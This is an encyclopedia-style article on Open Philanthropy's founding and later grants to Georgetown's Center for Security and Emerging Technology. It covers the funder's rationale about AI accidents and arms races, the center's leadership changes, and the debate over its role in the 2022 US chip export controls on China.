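# Open Philanthropy's $55 million founding grant for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

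## The 2019 grant, the new center and the money that followed

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research center in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington, D.C. Its staff study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect national and international security, and they share their findings with US officials, Congress and the press. One donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy, funded the center's creation. In January 2019 the foundation recommended $55 million over five years, and it later recommended further grants totaling nearly as much.

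Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of them also believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, so they care a great deal about reducing risks of human extinction. Open Philanthropy groups its AI grants under "global catastrophic risks", along with its grants on pandemics. CSET was unusual in that group because most of its intended audience worked in defense, intelligence and foreign policy.

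### Terms, goals and founders

Open Philanthropy explained the award on a page titled *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Georgetown would receive $55 million over five years, an average of $11 million a year. Luke Muehlhauser was the grant investigator, the staff member responsible for examining the proposal. He reviewed the page but did not write it, and CSET's staff also read it before publication. The page is therefore a good record of what the funder and grantee were willing to say publicly, but a weaker guide to any private doubts.

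CSET began with three goals:

- to assess developments in key technologies around the world, particularly in countries of interest to US policymakers;
- to write reports and give briefings that offered officials practical policy options;
- to prepare staff, students, faculty and affiliates for important jobs in the policy world.

Because of the training goal, an analyst who left for the White House would count as a success and not only as a loss.

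The founding director, Jason Matheny, headed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organization of the US intelligence agencies, from 2015 to 2018, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Earlier, he had worked for years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research into growing meat from cells. Open Philanthropy believed that he broadly shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible". That is close to a definition of effective altruism, though the foundation did not use the term.

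Most of Matheny's recruits had worked in or for the federal government. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had been a program manager at IARPA and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main China science and technology analyst at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works from public material. Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans for cyber operations in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Jamie Baker had served on the National Security Council staff and then for 15 years on the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the last four as chief judge. Tessa Baker, who ran operations, had consulted for several federal agencies. Ben Buchanan was a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft.

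Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy and plans, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Between the two jobs, she lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI for a research center at Oxford. She later ran CSET.

### The launch

Georgetown and Open Philanthropy announced the center on February 28, 2019. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, wrote only a few lines and referred readers to the grant page. In Georgetown University's longer announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Matheny said the center would start with AI because it was a subject "where the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply". CSET would keep pace with policymakers' needs on AI before expanding to other technologies. The university said it had been chosen over several other leading universities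 to host the center, and it credited its place in Washington's policy community.

Matheny gave no figures for demand or supply, and his center had just received $55 million to fill the gap. Mark Giordano, who directed Georgetown's program in science, technology and international affairs, gave some support to the claim about supply. He told the student newspaper The Hoya that faculty who worked on AI and cybersecurity were very hard to hire because industry wanted them too. Giordano's program also stood to gain from the new center, but a shortage of such people is easy to believe.

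The press mostly relayed the announcement. Friedman's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center*, in the trade outlet Campus Technology, reported that the center would focus on AI for two years. Early projects would cover scientific and industrial competitiveness, flows of talent and knowledge, and AI's interaction with other technologies. Anderson's (2019) *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology*, in The Washington Post, highlighted the AI workforce's reliance on foreign citizens and the protection of information from theft. Both reporters named Open Philanthropy as the funder. The agenda they described was largely about national competition and included little about accidents and arms races, which weighed heavily in Open Philanthropy's own reasons for the grant.

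### How large was it?

The grant may have been the largest for AI policy at the time, but the launch documents make narrower claims. Georgetown University called CSET the largest center in the United States focused on AI and policy. In February 2019 this can only have referred to money or plans, since CSET had hardly any staff. Higher Ed Dive reported the description only as a claim, writing "billed as the largest of its kind". The Hoya, a student paper, reported that Open Philanthropy had never given a larger sum to anyone. The foundation itself said only that the grant was "large compared to other individual grants we've made to date". It would probably have said so if the grant were its largest, so The Hoya's claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

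Open Philanthropy's other big AI grant of the period was $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, announced in March 2017 (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The deal also put the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board. Hoffman, who criticized the deal in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, described it at the time as the largest grant the foundation had ever made. CSET's total was almost twice as big, but the annual amounts were nearly equal. OpenAI received $10 million a year for three years, and CSET was to receive about $11 million a year for five. Most of the difference in total comes from the longer term of CSET's grant, and Open Philanthropy cited a new center's need for a long commitment as part of the reason for the grant's size.

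The $55 million grant was very large for a think tank and well above what Open Philanthropy had promised OpenAI. None of the launch coverage tried to rank it against every other funder of AI policy work, which would require those funders' records. Even with CSET included, Open Philanthropy was spending less each year on AI risk than on either global health or scientific research.

### The later grants

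The founding grant was meant to last until about the beginning of 2024, but Open Philanthropy added to it before then. In January 2021 it recommended another $8 million in general support, with particular reference to CSET's work on security and AI. A grantee may spend general support as it judges best. A much larger grant of $38.92 million over three years followed in August, again for general support and again with Muehlhauser as investigator, according to Open Philanthropy. The date comes from *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, an entry in the grant records of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

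Open Philanthropy also recommended a smaller grant, of $3.33 million over three years, through its biosecurity program rather than its AI program. It funded a study of dual-use research in the biosciences, which could serve medicine but could also help someone cause a disease outbreak. Andrew Snyder-Beattie was the grant's investigator. The foundation gives no date on its page for the grant, but describes it as following the August 2021 support.

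| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | five years | launch of CSET |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | not stated | general support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | three years | general support |
| 2021, probably August | $3,330,000 | three years | dual-use research in the biosciences |
| Total | $105,250,000 | | |

CSET announced its 2021 funding as a $42 million increase that its main funder had agreed to make to its grant, bringing total funds to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. No grant of exactly $42 million appears among the foundation's awards. CSET most likely added the $38.92 million and the $3.33 million and rounded the sum down from $42.25 million. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the center did not publish a breakdown, but the other numbers fit it. The founding grant plus $42 million is $97 million, so a total above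 $100 million must also include the $8 million from January or money from other donors.

CSET's later accounts remove most of the doubt about the total. Its fifth-anniversary report (CSET, 2023) listed Open Philanthropy as the only donor of $100 million or more. The next band, which listed the Hewlett Foundation, the Musk Foundation and the NobleReach Foundation, stopped at $6 million. Spread evenly over the seven calendar years from 2019 to 2025, the $105 million comes to about $15 million a year.

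### Three directors

Matheny left after two years, in March 2021, for the Biden White House, where FedScoop reported that he held three titles across the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Murdick moved up from data science to replace him, at first as interim director. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left, but it made the $38.92 million grant five months after his departure, with Murdick in charge.

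Murdick led CSET for more than four years. He now works elsewhere at Georgetown on how students can learn alongside AI without losing the habit of critical thinking, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*. CSET appointed Toner interim executive director from September 2, 2025. She still had the interim title when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*. By July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director. A former employee of the main funder now runs the center, which is one of several ties that critics of its independence have pointed to.

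The center grew quickly and then shrank a little. The 2019 plan was for about 20 researchers. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff by 2021 and 63 in 2023, according to its anniversary report. When Toner took over, she spoke of a "50-person team" in an interview that CSET excerpted in *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice*. The July 2026 list has 56 names, or 49 without the seven non-resident fellows and outside affiliates. Of the founding team, Toner and Hannas are still on the staff and Sulmeyer is an affiliate.

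CSET has also used some of the money to make grants to outside researchers through a program called Foundational Research Grants, which Toner directed before her promotion. The grants have funded technical work on questions such as how to secure AI systems against adversaries and how to let outsiders examine privately held models.

### Is Open Philanthropy still paying?

In his letter for the 2023 report, Murdick promised to diversify the center's funding during 2024. The donor list in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) no longer includes the center's main funder, either as Open Philanthropy or as Coefficient Giving. The list names two donors of $1 million or more, Craig Falls and Google.org. Eric Schmidt, the NobleReach Foundation, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation each gave at least $100,000, and smaller donors include Apple, the defense contractor Leidos and the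 chip designer Nvidia.

These lists do not show that the foundation has cut CSET off, because they count different things. The 2025 list covers only gifts made that year. The earlier ones seem to be running totals, since no donor gave $100 million in 2023 alone and most of the 2023 names reappear in CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That report puts Open Philanthropy in a band that starts at $10 million rather than $100 million, but this looks like a change in the bands rather than a drop in giving, since a running total cannot fall. The donor list in CSET's online *Funding Policy* still had Open Philanthropy at the top in September 2026. It used that name ten months after the foundation had dropped it, which suggests that the list records past gifts more than current ones.

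The lists show that CSET reported no new gift from Open Philanthropy in 2025. Earlier grants could still have been paying salaries that year, since CSET had expected those funds to last until 2025. Neither organization appears to have announced that the funding would be renewed or ended.

It is unclear whether the 2025 donors filled the gap, because CSET publishes ranges rather than exact amounts. Their gifts total between about $2.4 million and about $24 million, if Falls and Google.org each gave less than $10 million, as their place on the website's list implies. To match Open Philanthropy's average of $15 million a year, Falls and Google.org would have had to give more than $10 million between them.

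## Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant, and the risks it listed

Open Philanthropy hoped that CSET would get American security officials to worry about how AI could go wrong as well as about who would lead in it. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy argued roughly as follows:

1. If AI research keeps progressing quickly, people will demand government action on it more often.
2. Government action, such as a big funding decision or a new regulation, could greatly change AI's benefits and risks. Which actions would help depends on details that were hard to foresee in 2019.
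3. Good information and advice for officials is therefore valuable in itself, even before anyone knows which policies to recommend.
4. Officials in national security and foreign policy often focus too much on technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents or arms races.
5. Accidents and arms races are among the most important dangers of advanced AI, and a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse.
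6. Matheny's team understood these dangers, and officials would listen to it.

The need for good advice would justify funding almost any competent think tank. The foundation turned to the security world because of the worry about superiority, and it chose this center because of Matheny's reputation. Outsiders cannot check the evidence for that reputation, because it came from conversations with leaders in defense, intelligence and policy that the foundation treated as reference checks and kept anonymous.

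### Danzig's *Technology Roulette*

The foundation took its view of security officials from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. He set it out in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

Danzig accepted that the US military has strong reasons to want better technology than its rivals, above all because superior weapons deter attacks. But deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, because it only works on someone who is deciding whether to attack. American advances also soon spread to other countries, which will probably spend less on safety. More militaries then operate more complex systems, which interact in ways nobody planned. Danzig therefore expected progress toward superiority to raise the risk of losing control.

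Besides accidents and sabotage, he warned of emergent effects, meaning results that a whole system produces although no single part contains them. His main example was the outbreak of the First World War, which Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) recounted from an interview with him. Railroads, telegraphs and mass mobilization let the great powers field huge armies quickly, so each had a reason to strike before the others were ready. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without also fighting France, his generals told him that changing the plans would throw the army into chaos. Inspecting the railroads alone would not have revealed this danger. Cyber weapons can create similar pressure. A program written to exploit a flaw in an enemy's software becomes useless once the enemy fixes the flaw, so its owner may feel forced to "use it or lose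 it". Open Philanthropy used the same phrase in its list of dangers.

Danzig had little faith in the usual safeguard of leaving the final decision to a person, because that person sees the battle through data that machines have collected and sorted. In 2003 the computer in an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet. The operator did not override it, and the missile killed both crew members. Danzig wanted the military to design systems with failure in mind and to plan for accidents. He also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties.

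Danzig admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risks and that he saw no way to eliminate them. This exposes a weakness in Open Philanthropy's argument, because an official could understand every danger Danzig described and still choose to race if a rival's lead seemed worse. Better advice helps such an official much less than one who races without understanding the dangers.

The foundation's argument for the grant and the center's director also came from the same small circle. The foundation had funded Danzig's work at CNAS in 2017 and 2018, and it paid for outreach about the report. The report reproduced a checklist that Matheny used at IARPA before starting new research programs. According to Breaking Defense, the questions included how long a rival would need to turn a technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret developing it if someone stole it, and how foreign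 intelligence might misread the program. The checklist is good evidence that Matheny took these dangers seriously before a grant was at stake. But the overlap means that his reputation for caution and Danzig's diagnosis were not independent reasons for the grant.

Open Philanthropy called Matheny's team "uniquely well-positioned" to advise policymakers. His government experience was unusual, but other people in Washington were already warning about the perception of a race. In April 2019, two months after CSET's launch, CNAS (2019) argued in a commentary that this perception was the main danger for each country, because it would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

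### A bet on a rare success

Open Philanthropy called the grant "an excellent bet" within its "hits-based" framework, which Holden Karnofsky had explained in a 2016 essay for the foundation. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. In Karnofsky's example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He thought that a few enormous successes probably account for most of philanthropy's impact. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution.

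Several features of the CSET grant follow from this approach. Karnofsky did not require strong evidence in advance, because efforts to influence policy are hard to test. He preferred to give strong leaders money with few conditions, and he did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Staff made the decision from internal documents, and other staff then prepared a public version. The internal case for the grant may therefore have been stronger, or at least more detailed, than the published one.

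Another of Karnofsky's principles fits CSET less well. He was wary of ideas that serve a well-resourced interest, because other funders have reason to pay for them. Defense agencies and their contractors have an obvious interest in research on how to stay ahead of China, but less reason to pay for research on how staying ahead could backfire. CSET therefore looks best as a hits-based grant if it did a good deal of research on that risk.

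The bet also looks worse if failure could do harm rather than just waste money. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Muehlhauser described a hypothetical $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, and he encountered it more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other fields.

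Some effective altruists had questioned hits-based giving well before CSET existed. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to have it done. The question was fair, because unless someone counts the successes, a funder can explain away any failure as one of the misses it expected.

### The listed risks

Open Philanthropy's first reservation was that advice on advanced AI might be premature, because so little was known about the subject. The worry was justified on the largest questions. In 2020 Muehlhauser still did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it by favoring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. He was equally unsure whether faster AI progress would be good or bad. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*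 (2021), he reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues, who agreed on very little, perhaps even less than a few years before.

CSET had useful things to say about narrower subjects much earlier. Muehlhauser's 2021 post listed its research on computer chip supply chains among the work since 2015 that he had found most informative. He had recommended the funding, so he was not a neutral judge, but the list was short and left out most of the foundation's grantees. Effective altruists still argue about whether CSET's advice on chips made the world safer.

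The foundation also feared that CSET would draw attention to AI and so bring on heavy government involvement, especially regulation, before anyone knew how to do it well. In 2019 it counted caution about early regulation among CSET's virtues. By 2025 this caution was no longer a main theme for either organization, and the foundation had largely dropped its worry about regulating the most serious risks. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in the foundation's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that governments had many policy tools they "can and should use right now" against catastrophic risks, though they remained skeptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. When Congress considered a moratorium on state regulation of AI that year, three CSET analysts likewise opposed it, arguing in an article quoted in CSET's annual report that it would stifle innovation and endanger national security.

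The other two reservations were about CSET itself, which depended on Matheny and, like any new institution, could face unforeseen difficulties. It had few visible difficulties in its early years, and by August 2021 it had produced more than 120 reports.

Open Philanthropy's published list omits the risk that the center's research would encourage the pursuit of superiority, which the foundation itself argued was dangerous. The center would study competition with China for an audience already focused on superiority. Karnofsky's essay had advised asking how much damage a misguided project could do, and encouraging that pursuit was an obvious candidate for the worst case. The foundation may have discussed this risk privately and trusted Matheny's caution, in which case his departure mattered even more than it admitted.

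### Matheny's departure

Open Philanthropy had warned that it might reconsider its support without Matheny, and he left for the White House in March 2021. He was still in charge that January, when Open Philanthropy named him as the center's leader on the page for its second grant. He did not return to CSET, but became president of the RAND Corporation, a much larger policy research organization, in July 2022, according to GovConWire's *Jason Matheny to Become RAND Corp President, CEO* (2022).

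Open Philanthropy announced the large renewal of August 2021 in a few sentences, without giving reasons or mentioning Matheny. The public explanation came from CSET, which called the money a "vote of confidence" in its work and its policy outcomes. Murdick, its director, told the student newspaper, The Hoya, that the first grant was "basically a risk" and the second was "validation funding" (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). A director would naturally describe a renewal that way, and his words don't show what Open Philanthropy thought.

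Still, the decision to renew is easy to understand. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had little to judge except Matheny and the people he had recruited, but by 2021 it could read the center's reports and see where its staff had gone. Murdick came from the founding team, and Matheny's White House post was the sort of job CSET meant to prepare people for. The renewal suggests that Open Philanthropy came to value the center apart from its founder, though Matheny may still have been necessary, since he had chosen the team and lent it his reputation.

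### Work on accidents, automated research and racing

CSET did some of the work proposed in the 2019 argument. In a 2021 CSET brief, *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner recommended that governments share information about accidents, invest in safety research and testing, and cooperate across borders. These recommendations were close to Danzig's. Wyatt Hoffman of CSET studied an emergent effect in which states that use machine learning to defend their computer networks could drive each other into more aggressive and destabilizing encounters.

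More recently, the center took up automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Berger and Oehlsen described early modeling that suggested this could create a feedback loop and dramatically speed up progress, which would leave governments less time to react. In the summer of 2025, CSET held a closed workshop for experts who disagreed strongly about the prospect. They identified where they agreed, clarified their actual disagreements and worked out what further data would help. The center published a report on the subject, *When AI Builds AI*. Toner noted that people in the AI industry talked about automated research constantly, while policymakers barely discussed it. Bringing such a subject to officials early is close to what Open Philanthropy had funded the center to do.

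The center's most direct challenge to the pursuit of superiority was Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, which CSET published in September 2026. Lohn argued that winning the AI race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit. A country must first turn better AI into a specific advantage, such as faster decisions in battle. It then needs a plan for turning that advantage into victory while an opponent tries to stop it. Lohn expected AI to be decisive in some cases, but he thought other bottlenecks and enemy countermeasures would limit their number, and that any lead in AI might be too small and brief to matter much. He described six ways to seek victory, including dominance, which he identified as the main American approach, and cooperation, in which countries share supply chains and rewards.

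Lohn strengthened Danzig's case with a different argument. Danzig warned that pursuing superiority increases the risk of accidents, while Lohn doubted that superiority would bring as much as policymakers expect. If both are right, the United States is accepting a higher risk of accidents for a smaller benefit than expected.

Most of the work that CSET highlighted for 2025, however, was about competition. The center published research on Chinese military purchases of AI, testified to Congress on trade secrets and technology transfer, and held a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". It also published several reports on China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. Its events that year dealt far more with keeping ahead than with accidents. Research on a rival need not encourage a race, though, and officials who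 wrongly fear a rival's lead may race harder than well-informed ones. For 2026, Toner planned to expand the center's work on the most advanced AI and on the American and Chinese technology industries.

Open Philanthropy's emphasis also changed. In 2019 it stressed the dangers of pursuing superiority, but in 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that democracies should keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. Danzig could have agreed with them, since he never opposed superiority as a goal.

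### How effective altruists judged the grant

Muehlhauser's posts from 2020 and 2021 are the fullest public account of how the grant fitted the foundation's plans. He wanted to improve the outcome of transformative AI, the foundation's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2020 he presented CSET as an example of better advice for governments, particularly on technology competition between great powers. In 2021 he guessed that if a decisive period for AI came before 2100, security officials in the United States and China would make many of the most important decisions. On that view, a center that earned officials' trust early could be valuable later, even if its first reports had little effect.

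A reader of the 2021 post objected that useful goals were easier to find than Muehlhauser thought, and gave the example of making sure that people with influence over AI were well equipped to make good decisions when it counted. CSET was founded for a very similar reason. Muehlhauser replied that his colleagues did not agree even on this goal. Some doubted that making governments smarter about AI would be decisive, and others thought it could do harm. The reader then added that smart officials also needed good incentives and room to act. Neither of them explained how a think tank could solve this problem, which Danzig's argument also raises.

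Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, was more favorable. It recommended CSET as one of four organizations in a report on safeguarding the long-term future, according to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. In an online discussion, another effective altruist classed CSET with projects that help the movement work out its later strategy, rather than those that directly leave the world better prepared. That description fits the chip research Muehlhauser found so informative, but it is an odd one for a center whose main purpose was to advise the government.

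None of these judgments quantify CSET's impact. Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, tested whether the impact of such groups could be quantified, but did not produce estimates that would allow a ranking. He wrote that such estimates would require first resolving the remaining uncertainties about each organization, then converting very different kinds of impact into a common unit.

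## CSET, the chip export controls and the argument over China

The policy that people most often credit to CSET, or blame on it, is the US export controls of October 7, 2022. Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods or technology abroad, or require a license first. The 2022 controls were meant to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. CSET's staff had written about such controls since 2019, and several had since gone to work in the White House. But CSET's staff had argued for controls on the machines and against a broad ban on selling the chips, and the government imposed both the controls and the ban.

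### What the government restricted

The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that handles export licenses. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explained that China was using advanced computing to modernize its military, to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to track its citizens. The bureau considered the matter urgent and issued the rule before asking for public comments.

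The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, published a detailed early account. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* divided the policy into four parts:

1. Companies could no longer sell China the most powerful AI chips. The limit applied to chips that could perform 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Data centers need such chips, but game consoles do not.
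2. Chinese companies could no longer design such chips with American software and have a factory abroad make them.
3. Chinese factories could no longer buy American equipment for making advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the limit was about 16 nanometers. The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and smaller is better.
4. Chinese toolmakers could no longer buy American parts to build such equipment themselves.

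A ban on chip sales alone would have given Chinese chip designers a protected home market. The other three parts made it much harder for them to supply that market.

Sellers could still apply for a license, but the bureau would normally refuse. It said it would consider equipment sales case by case if the factory in China belonged to a company from the United States or a friendly country. The rule also applied to foreign companies that relied on American software or tools, as nearly all advanced chipmakers do.

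### What CSET had recommended

CSET's advice on export controls dates back to a letter about AI that Matheny (2019) sent the Commerce Department on January 10, 2019, seven weeks before Georgetown announced the center. He started from the premise that the world would be less safe if democracies lost their lead in AI, and he did not mention accidents or arms races. Most of the letter was about which parts of AI a government could control.

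Software was a poor choice for export controls because people can easily copy it, regulators would struggle to define it, and limits on sharing research would drive away the foreign scientists American companies depend on. Chipmaking equipment was much more promising, because firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94% of it. Lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, cost $120 million a set and was too large and fragile to smuggle easily.

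Matheny opposed controls on the chips themselves because he expected China to respond by making its own, as it had done before. When the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer, China used a domestic design, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Chinese chipmakers gained money and experience.

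In February 2020, CSET's Carrick Flynn argued in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* that chip controls would backfire unless strict controls on chipmaking equipment came first. Without that equipment, China could not replace the chips it lost.

Saif Khan, another CSET researcher, then worked out the strategy with Flynn in a paper for the Brookings Institution, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020). They wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse China advanced chipmaking equipment but keep selling it chips for peaceful commercial use. Chinese factories would then fall behind, and Chinese companies would have to buy their best chips from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, which could refuse to supply China's army and surveillance agencies. They estimated that the equipment controls would cut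 China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. After adjusting for the quality of the chips, they expected a drop from 3% to 0.2%.

Khan (2021) made the case for dependence again, at greater length, in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. That March he told the Senate that export controls could help democracies keep their lead in chips. In the same testimony he advised looking for ways to work with China to build confidence and avoid races to the bottom.

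The National Security Commission on AI gave similar advice. It had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment by January 2020, when the lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady wrote *Federal AI Panel Report May Help Guide New Export Controls*. The commission made its better-known proposal, that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, in its final report of March 2021. Matheny sat on the commission, so its advice was not fully independent of CSET's.

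| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Matheny recommends equipment controls to the Commerce Department |
| November 2019 | The National Security Commission on AI publishes its interim report |
| February and April 2020 | Flynn's paper, then Khan and Flynn's |
| September 2020 | Matheny urges the House Budget Committee to support joint equipment controls with allies |
| January 2021 | Khan's paper on supply chains |
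| March 2021 | Khan testifies to the Senate; Matheny joins the White House |
| April 2021 | Khan joins the National Security Council staff |
| July 2022 | Matheny becomes president of RAND |
| October 7, 2022 | The Commerce Department issues the controls |

Ben Buchanan of CSET's founding team also took a White House post in 2021 and later became its special adviser on AI. Matheny left the White House three months before the rule came out, but the government may well have been preparing it while he was there.

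The final policy differed from CSET's advice in three ways. It banned sales of the best AI chips to everyone in China, including ordinary companies. Its equipment controls were milder, since Khan and Flynn had wanted to deny China lithography machines that could make 45-nanometer chips, which are several generations older than 16-nanometer chips. The United States also acted alone at first, although CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* had warned that China might buy from other countries' firms unless the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in.

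The timing of the government's chip controls partly reconciles them with Flynn's advice. He had objected to chip controls without equipment controls, and the government imposed both within about five weeks of each other. But even with equipment controls in place, he had recommended only narrow limits on who could buy chips and for what use.

### Would the rule have come anyway?

Some version of the chip export controls would probably have happened without CSET. The US government had been adding Chinese supercomputing organizations to its list of restricted buyers since 2015. By the time Khan and Flynn published their paper, the Dutch government had already declined to renew a license to ship the most advanced lithography machines to China.

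The government also had its own reason to give up on narrow controls. After the Intel ban, a Chinese military university kept getting the processors through shell companies, according to CSIS. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the army access to civilian technology, made it hard to sell to civilian buyers without also supplying the army. Biden's officials concluded that the only way to keep chips from the army was to stop selling them to China at all. Matheny and Flynn had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same ban, which makes CSET an unlikely source for that part of the policy.

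The officials in charge also had wider aims. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced that being "only a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough, as CNAS (2023) reported. He said the United States would now seek "as large of a lead as possible". Alan Estevez, who ran the export control bureau, had a long career as a defense official before that, according to The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. Both parties in Congress welcomed the controls and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

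CSET may still have made a real contribution. Khan worked on Sullivan's staff and knew the supply chain as well as almost anyone in government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* named CSET, RAND and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among those who appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. If CSET had an effect, it was most likely on the equipment controls, since it had spent three years explaining which machines mattered and who made them. Its research may have sped up the policy or improved its design, but the public record cannot show how much.

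### The case against CSET

The socialist magazine Jacobin assigned CSET and its allies far more responsibility for the controls, and criticized them for it. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that public documents showed longtermists to be "key players" in the decision. It relied mostly on the testimony, papers and White House jobs listed above, but also cited Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official who joined CSET in February 2022 and praised the controls before Congress a year later. A sequel, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, went further, saying the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

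That is too strong, because CSET had advised against a central part of the policy. Jacobin also dated the commission's two-generation goal to 2019, which makes the idea look older than it was. It treated Schmidt, who chaired the commission, as part of the longtermist network. In *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a discussion on the EA Forum, several effective altruists objected that he had never endorsed longtermism and saw AI as a dangerous technology that America should get first, much as others had seen the atomic bomb. One of them thought the case for including Matheny in the network was much stronger. Another thought the label mattered little, since people who worry about AI risk can do harm whatever they call themselves.

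The stronger criticism is that CSET helped to start the kind of race its funder feared, even if it did not write the rule. Effective altruists made this argument themselves in November 2024, after a congressional commission proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI at least as smart as people. In the discussion of Larks's forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), Karthik Tadepalli argued that export controls are enough to set off an arms race. He reasoned that the controls amount to a declaration of hostility and force two economies apart, and that countries that trade less have less to lose from a race and more to gain. He concluded that anyone in AI policy who supports the controls must find an arms race acceptable.

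Habryka, another participant, would not go that far, but had thought from the start that the export control work was bad and likely to make a race worse. Other effective altruists had celebrated the controls as a great success. This was one reason Habryka came to suspect that the movement's future AI policy work would do more harm than good, though a bigger reason was the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement.

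Tadepalli's conclusion does not quite follow. A person could support controls because they believed the race had already begun and that a large American lead would leave more time for safety. Khan and Flynn's plan would also have preserved much of the trade that Tadepalli valued, because China would have kept buying chips. The argument is stronger against Biden's policy than against CSET's proposal. Even so, CSET's plan was meant to hold China back and keep it dependent, and China had good reason to resent that.

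### The defense of CSET

Dicentra replied in another forum discussion, under a post by Ben_West, recalling that CSET under Matheny was known for opposing escalation with China. Much of its early research showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than people in Washington widely believed. Dicentra added that effective altruists joined this work because they thought false fears in the security world were making an arms race more likely. If that is right, CSET was doing what Open Philanthropy had hoped for. Dicentra called the effect of the export controls ambiguous.

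Habryka agreed that Helen Toner had written a lot to calm fears of China, but still saw the controls as a central example of hawkishness. Everything he had read about the controls described beating China in AI as their main motive. Dicentra answered that some supporters liked the controls because they slowed China without speeding up American AI. These supporters wanted a bigger lead, but not by investing more in AI.

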